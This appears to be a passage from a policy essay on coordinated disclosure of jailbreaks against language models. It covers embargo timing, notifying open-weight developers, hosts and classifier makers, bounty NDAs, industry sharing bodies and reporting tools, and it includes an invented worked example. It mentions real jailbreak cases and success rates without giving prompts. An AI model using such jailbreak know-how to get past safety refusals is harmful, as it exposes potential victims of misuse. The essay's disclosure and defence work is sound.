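Evidence from software suggests that publication speeds up repairs. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites 2010 research by Arora and colleagues, which found that vendors released patches faster after disclosure. It also describes a 2008 model in which a planner picks the disclosure date to hurry the vendor without making the patch much worse. Google's Project Zero reported faster repairs under its deadlines too. But no developer in the jailbreak cases above has said that a publication date made it work faster, and a deadline can do little to hurry a company that doesn't think it can fix a jailbreak.

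Economists who have studied software disclosure disagree about publishing at once. According to *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), simulations that Arora co-authored suggested that immediate publication is not the best policy, while Nizovtsev and Thursby showed that it can be an equilibrium. An equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, can persist even if users would be better off with a wait. Nizovtsev and Thursby also suggested that the pressure of immediate publication might improve software in the long run, which the simple model above leaves out.

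*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) poses a similar choice as an ethical puzzle. A company needs six months to patch a flaw, and attackers need three months after publication to develop an attack. Users face three months of attacks if the researchers publish at once, but none if they wait for the patch. If the company could patch the flaw in under three months, publishing at once would do no harm.

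That grace period is rare for jailbreaks. Readers can paste a working prompt from a paper into a chatbot immediately, and *Jailbreak Foundry* showed in tests that AI tools can quickly rebuild an attack from its description. It is therefore more realistic to assume, as in the simple model, that the harm from a jailbreak rises on the day of publication.

### Reasons to publish sooner

If other people can easily find the same jailbreak, secrecy may protect less than the finder thinks. Others found the trick behind the training-data attack within about a month, and two Microsoft employees independently found Crescendo. 0DIN splits the reward when two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days of each other.

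If the other people use the jailbreak quietly, *a* is higher than the finder supposes, and an embargo may be pointless. If one of them publishes it at week 3, the total in the example with a = 1 is 39, still well below the 60 from publishing on the first day, and the developer has had three weeks to work on the fix. The chance that somebody else will publish is therefore a good reason to notify the developer quickly and to be ready to publish if the jailbreak becomes public, but a weak reason to skip the embargo.

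Another argument is that the public needs a warning. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, argues that when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, each day without a warning does users more harm. It normally allows only seven days for such flaws. This situation resembles the case of a = 9.

How much a warning helps depends on what people can do with it. Users could protect themselves from Whisper Leak, and Microsoft advised them to avoid sensitive subjects on untrusted networks or to use a VPN, which hides where their traffic is going. This advice came more than four months after the providers learned of the problem. With a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, and the possible victims may never have used the chatbot. A business that has built a product on the model can add a filter, but most people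 can only trust the model's refusals less. An early alert like Project Zero's would give them enough information to do that.

Academics also worry that another team will publish first. The worry is realistic, since two papers with similar findings appeared shortly after Yong and colleagues published theirs in 2023. Being beaten to publication hurts the researcher, not the public, but fewer researchers will notify anyone if the norm makes them lose credit for their work. A bounty can make this worse, because someone who signs a contract with 0DIN must keep the details confidential until 0DIN's disclosure date, which may never arrive for a flaw in a model.

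Researchers can protect their claim without releasing everything:

- **Publishing in two stages.** *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), which concerns payment systems for AI agents, appeared in July 2026, the month its authors notified the vendors. They withheld the exploits and the exact location of the flaws until a 90-day embargo ended on 4 October.
- **Publishing the defence first.** *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents and prints a defence in full. Its authors hold back the complete attack templates for 90 days, or longer if a vendor is working on a fix.
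- **Committing to the files.** *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) offers reviewers and developers a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from files that stay private. Anyone who later receives the files can check that they match. If the researchers published the code on a known date, it could also establish that they had the result by then.

Publishing in stages is riskier for jailbreaks, because even a summary can give the method away. A commitment avoids this problem, since the code by itself reveals nothing.

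### Reasons to wait longer

Mozilla acknowledges in its rules for bugs in its own software that hasty disclosure can give attackers a short-term advantage, because many users are slow to install updates. Users of hosted chatbots don't have to install updates, so the argument for a long wait before publishing a jailbreak depends on how long the developer takes to fix it.

Retraining a model can take a long time. Rivasseau calls jailbreak findings like his "inherently complex to fix", and points out that his attack has far too many variants for a developer to train on each. The defence he recommended, mandatory reasoning, costs customers money, and Anthropic introduced it only with a new model. If a developer can stop a jailbreak only in its next release, the release date is the *T* in the simple model, and the finder has reason to ask for that date.

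A quick filter can shorten the wait even if retraining takes months. In the example with a = 1, suppose that a filter at week 3 cuts the weekly harm from publishing from 10 to 3 and changes nothing else. Secrecy also causes a weekly loss of 3 (1 in harm and 2 in lost warnings and research), so the finder gains nothing by waiting longer. Slow retraining therefore justifies a long embargo only when no such stopgap works. A stopgap can come quickly, as when Anthropic announced its classifier for Fable 5 only 18 days after the government's directive.

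The finder often can't tell how work on a fix is going. Some security firms treat silence as a sign that no fix is coming. Under modzero's *Disclosure Policy*, vendors get 90 days, but the firm publishes immediately if a vendor ignores several messages in the first 14 days. Applied to Google, that rule would have let Rivasseau publish on 3 June 2026, two days before he noted that Gemini 3 Flash seemed to have improved. A finder who hears nothing should test the attack again before giving up on a fix. The same test can show that an embargo is no longer needed.

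The case for a long wait is clearest when publication could lead to severe misuse. If a jailbreak gives real help with a biological weapon, *b* may be hundreds of times larger than *c*, and even a fix that takes half a year is worth waiting for. But severity also raises *a*, because a single person who quietly finds the jailbreak may be enough to cause a disaster. That makes it urgent to tell the developer, though it doesn't make publication any safer. A gap like the 50 days before OpenAI heard about the training-data attack would be hard to defend. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the finder may have to withhold the method indefinitely.

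## Whom to notify when one attack works on many models

People who have downloaded an open-weight model keep that version, so its maker can't protect them by fixing a jailbreak. Telling the maker can still help, because the maker can train its next release to resist the attack, protect any chatbot it runs on its own servers, and update any safeguard classifier it publishes, such as Meta's Llama Guard. But people who run their own copies of the model can leave the classifier switched off.

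Notifying the maker of an open-weight model is worthwhile even if it only helps the next release, because nobody can recall that release either once it is out. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did well in the *Jailbreak Foundry* tests, which suggests that such models can be fairly resistant from the start.

If a finder notifies only one developer, attackers can switch to other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that combined publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. The attacks produced 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone whom Claude refuses can therefore try Grok. Attacks that work on one model can also fail on another, so a finder should test a model before telling its developer that it is affected.

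### Who could act on a notice

Many organizations may use the same open-weight model. Some fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. Cloud companies run it for customers, and other businesses build products on it.

| Recipient | What it could do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Train the next release to resist the attack and protect its own hosted service | The method and working prompts |
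| Groups that fine-tuned the model | Test and retrain their versions, or add a filter | The method, or a filter that someone else has built |
| Companies that host the model | Filter inputs and outputs for all their customers | Working prompts for testing the filter |
| Makers of safeguard classifiers | Train the classifier on imitations of the attack | A few working prompts |
| Large deployers | Add a filter, restrict risky features and watch for misuse | A warning and practical advice |

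Hosting companies are easy to overlook. The 2023 training-data attack, for example, apparently still worked on a Microsoft-hosted service after OpenAI's fix. The Whisper Leak team says it notified 28 providers, including hosts. A host can also protect customers still using an old version of an open-weight model, which the original developer can't do. But a company that only stores model files for download can do little more than post a warning or remove the files.

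The maker of a classifier could protect many services at once by updating it. But if the classifier is open-weight, attackers can download the old and new versions and compare what they block, which may help them work out the attack. The maker should therefore agree on a release date with the others who were notified.

Groups that have fine-tuned the model are the hardest to reach, because even the original developer may not know who they are. Longpre and colleagues defer the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work on their reporting tool, FLARE-AI. Someone who finds such an attack might write to the few best-known groups and rely on a public notice to reach the rest.

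### Reaching open-weight developers

A finder has little guidance on how to reach the best-known open-weight developers. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its flaw-reporting programme. Longpre and colleagues' survey of prominent reporting systems covers forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen team, though these companies may still have a reporting form or contact address.

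DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC in 2025, which shows that a report can reach a Chinese open-weight developer, at least when a well-known coordinator sends it.

Researchers differ in whom they notify. The *Re-Mask and Redirect* team contacted even the small research groups whose models it had tested. It is unclear whether the suffix team told even a company as large as Meta. Alotaibi and Ahmed notified nobody, but offered the attacks to developers who asked. A small research group probably has fewer people watching for such papers than OpenAI does, so it is less likely to learn of the offer.

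### A worked example

Suppose a researcher builds a universal jailbreak using an open-weight model from a company called Alder. It succeeds on 90% of harmful requests to Alder's model, and it also works on closed services run by Birch (60%), Cedar (30%) and Dogwood (5%). Alder runs its own chatbot and plans to release a new model in two months. Six other companies host Alder's current model or make classifiers for it, and 40 large businesses have built products on it. The companies and numbers are invented.

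The researcher could proceed as follows.

1. On the first day, write to all four developers. Each message gives the kind of harm, the versions tested, the success rates, a proposed publication date and the names of the other recipients. It asks for a named contact and a secure way to send the rest.
2. When a contact replies, send the full method, any program that generates the attack, and a few working prompts. Send no harmful outputs except redacted excerpts.
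3. About two weeks later, send working prompts to the six hosts and classifier makers, with any advice from the developers about which filters help.
4. One to two weeks before publication, warn the 40 businesses that Alder's model has a serious weakness and recommend a filter, without explaining the attack.
5. On the publication date, issue a public notice that can also reach people who have fine-tuned the model. Describe the attack only in general terms and withhold the method and prompts, because existing copies of Alder's model will still be vulnerable.

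Alder will soon release a model that it can't recall, so telling it even a few weeks late could do harm. That is a reason not to make Alder wait, even though Birch, Cedar and Dogwood can probably protect their users sooner. If Alder ran no service and planned no further release, it could do much less with the full method, and a summary might be enough.

The researcher should also notify Dogwood on the first day. Even a 5% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, and Dogwood's engineers might find a variant that works better. If the researcher names the other recipients, the companies can coordinate a date, but each company also learns that its competitors have a problem. A researcher who fears that one of them will use this in its marketing can leave out the names until all four have agreed to keep the finding confidential.

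If nobody at one company replies, the researcher should look for another contact there before sending the method. A general support inbox is a poor place to send a working universal jailbreak, since the researcher can't know who will read it.

### Reaching more people without a leak

Any organization that receives the working attack could leak it. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before publication, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organizations is 1 − 0.98^n.

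| Who receives the working attack | Organizations | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The four developers | 4 | 8% |
| The developers, hosts and classifier makers | 10 | 18% |
| All of these and the 40 businesses | 50 | 64% |

If a leak would cause 100 units of harm, sharing the attack with one more organization adds at most 2 units of expected harm. That risk is worth taking for a host whose filter would prevent 10 units, but not for a business that could prevent only half a unit. The business can still get the warning in step 4, which would do far less damage if it leaked.

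The 2% figure is invented, and the real risk would vary by company. A small company where two engineers see the report may be safer than a large one that circulates it to hundreds of staff. The Crescendo team trusted five companies with its attack for three months. None of the finders in the earlier cases reports that a recipient leaked an attack, though a leak could go unnoticed.

Leaks also do more lasting damage when the attack works on an open-weight model. Birch, Cedar and Dogwood might block a leaked attack within days, but the attack would keep working on copies of Alder's model for as long as people used them.

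### When a bounty agreement forbids a second report

The researcher could not safely follow this plan after submitting the jailbreak to a bounty programme that requires secrecy. Under the terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (a non-disclosure agreement). OpenAI still requires an NDA in the later programme for GPT-5.6.

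The rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, dated 16 March 2026, forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second affected developer. Under Anthropic's wording, it is safest to ask permission first. Confidentiality agreements often exclude what a person already knew, so someone who found the attack on Alder's model before joining might argue that the agreement doesn't cover it. But few independent researchers could afford to test that argument in court.

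The prizes also encourage people to submit before they warn anyone else. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five of its biology questions, so a participant who spent a week writing to other companies might have lost the money.

The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic's participants receive its test questions and may learn how its classifiers work, and both would help attackers. An agreement could protect that information and still let participants report the jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for such reports, and another for governments.

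Anthropic could itself pass the jailbreak on to other developers, since participants agree that it may share their submissions for safety research and related purposes. But participants cannot make it do so, and may never learn whether it did.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each of them, and promises never to restrict such reports. But the policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites and applications, and excludes adversarial testing of models. Anthropic directs people with jailbreaks to its user safety email address.

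Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants don't sign an NDA, may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure after the government's directive, not because these jailbreaks are less dangerous.

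Another possible explanation is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after a developer blocks the jailbreak, whereas a software flaw usually matters less once fixed. This would justify keeping harmful outputs secret, but it is a poor reason to stop a participant from warning another developer whose model gives the same instructions. Until the terms change, a finder who knows that several models are affected should notify all their developers before signing an agreement, or get written permission to notify the others.

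### Separate letters

Sending each company a separate letter lets the researcher decide what each one sees without having to trust a go-between. This works well for Alder and the three closed services, because the researcher already knows their models are affected.

The main drawback of notifying many developers is the time it takes. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher might want to notify a dozen organizations, and that filling in their forms could take a day or more.

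The forms also often omit information that recipients want. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the finder gained access to it and where the finder was, since laws differ between places. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. Recipients also consider it critical to know whether the finder has published or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a question about this. A finder can include all of this without being asked.

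Letters reach only the organizations the finder thinks of. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors, or the companies that build on their models, have the same weakness. With separate letters, the finder also has to negotiate a publication date with every company, and one may want two weeks while another wants six months.

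### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies can also tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists its six members in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their models, dangerous capabilities, and flaws, including jailbreaks.

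In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum says it had already helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It doesn't name the jailbreaks, but many-shot jailbreaking may have been one of them.

The agreement deals with two problems that an individual letter can't. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, so the Forum set up legal arrangements for these exchanges. The agreement also limits recipients to nine kinds of use, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Presumably, a member couldn't advertise using a competitor's jailbreak that it learned of through the Forum.

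It is hard to tell how much the agreement has achieved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year after the signing, reports that members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks. In May 2026 the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements, but it gave no figures and described no particular fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement more and to publish how much they use it.

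The agreement covers only members, which leaves out many open-weight developers. Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, are members, but Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the May list. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, was not on it either. If only Birch and Cedar were members in the worked example, the researcher would have to persuade one of them to pass the jailbreak on, and Alder and Dogwood would still not be told.

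The Forum argues that keeping its agreement narrow brings together the teams that build defences and gives them information they can use. A small group also reduces the risk of a leak. In early 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and it was still working on this in May. This would probably help a company like Mistral before it helped a university group with an open-weight model.

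Chinese developers may have to wait longer to hear about a jailbreak, because some members use the Forum to protect themselves from Chinese competitors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use it to share information about attempts to train rival models on their models' answers. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, and it has accused DeepSeek of such copying. Neither side has much reason to trust the other with an unfixed jailbreak. This is bad for the public, because people outside China can also download and misuse DeepSeek's models.

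The Forum has also drafted a scale that could help people decide how widely to share a jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on four measures, each from zero to three, and developers could use it across companies' models. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

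### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

A neutral coordinator can accept a report from anyone and contact developers that don't share information with each other. FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is supposed to make this easier by preparing one report for many recipients.

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.
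2. The finder fills in at least six fields and at most about 30, depending on the earlier answers.
3. The tool creates a report in a standard format and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it.
4. The finder changes the list if necessary, then downloads the report or has the tool send it.

So far the tool can send reports to only some of the organizations on its list. When Zhu and colleagues released it, they described it as a demonstration that sent reports to a few organizations that had agreed to take part. Until more join, finders will have to download the report and send it to most recipients themselves, which is still quicker than writing each recipient a report from scratch.

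Finders who are keeping a jailbreak confidential should check the suggested recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed the tool to include incident databases automatically, and these exist partly to make problems public, so someone who accepted the whole list could end the embargo by accident. It would also be safer to describe the attack in the form and send working prompts only after a recipient replies.

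CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Carnegie Mellon University says that a report from FLARE-AI enters VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for handling cases. Staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, a standard identifier for software flaws, and publish a notice.

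In the worked example, involving CERT/CC would most help the hosts and the 40 businesses. Their security staff may already follow its notices, and CERT/CC is used to warning companies that build on someone else's product.

Existing copies of Alder's model would still be vulnerable when CERT/CC's usual 45-day embargo ended. In its 2025 advisory, CERT/CC described two jailbreaks in general terms without printing any prompts. Before sending CERT/CC the full method, the researcher should ask whether it would be at least as careful with this jailbreak.

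### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization that specializes in jailbreaks and does more than pass on reports. It would have four functions:

- accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked, under agreements that let them describe their work publicly after a fix or a set period
- rate every jailbreak on the same scale, with outside specialists checking the most serious outputs
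- notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, set a limited embargo, and help developers share mitigations
- pay finders from a fund that the developers contribute to, help them publish with credit, and release figures on how many jailbreaks it receives, how serious they are and how long fixes take

The researcher in the worked example could then get paid without promising one company to keep the jailbreak from the others. Sending the report to everyone at once would also stop a developer from protecting itself before it warns its competitors. The published figures would help show how often developers act on the reports they receive.

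Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't address some difficulties that the proposal raises for open-weight models. A research group that releases a model for free may have no money for the fund. If the clearinghouse notified only contributors, it would leave out many of the developers that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out too. It would also have to decide whether someone who hosts the model, or a company that has fine-tuned it, counts as an affected developer.

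Identity checks could help keep criminals from using the clearinghouse to collect bounties or learn about fixes. They would also deter some finders, including those who publish under pseudonyms. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow anonymous reports, so finders who want to stay anonymous already have few choices.

### Central stores and absent developers

A clearinghouse could also become a target. Longpre and colleagues warn that attackers would want any central collection of unfixed flaws. Their tool reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, although each recipient still keeps a copy.

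Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse might host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would contain many working jailbreaks. If someone stole the datasets, every developer would have to respond at once, and open-weight developers could do nothing about copies already in use. The clearinghouse could reduce the damage by deleting the prompts once developers had them, but then it would have no datasets to share. A compromise would be to keep only imitations that no longer worked on hosted services, though some might still work on open-weight models.

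A coordinator also cannot make developers cooperate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that FLARE-AI depends on companies choosing to engage with it. Small developers may want to take part but lack the staff, and Longpre and colleagues expect large organizations to find it easier to connect their systems to the tool.

The usual way to put pressure on an unresponsive software vendor is to set a publication date. This is riskier with an open-weight model, because publishing the method would endanger anyone its misuse could harm, including people who have never dealt with the developer. The coordinator could instead announce that the developer had received a serious report and not replied, without describing the attack.

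Another group, an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations led by NVIDIA, wants to include open-weight developers from the start. In August 2026 it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems equally, notify affected organizations promptly and prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings. But SAFE is still a draft and concentrates on security incidents involving AI agents, so it may not accept a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused.

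For now, the researcher in the worked example would do best to write to the four developers directly and ask CERT/CC to help with the hosts and businesses. If Birch or Cedar belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the researcher could also ask that developer to share its mitigation there and to send the same advice to Alder and Dogwood.
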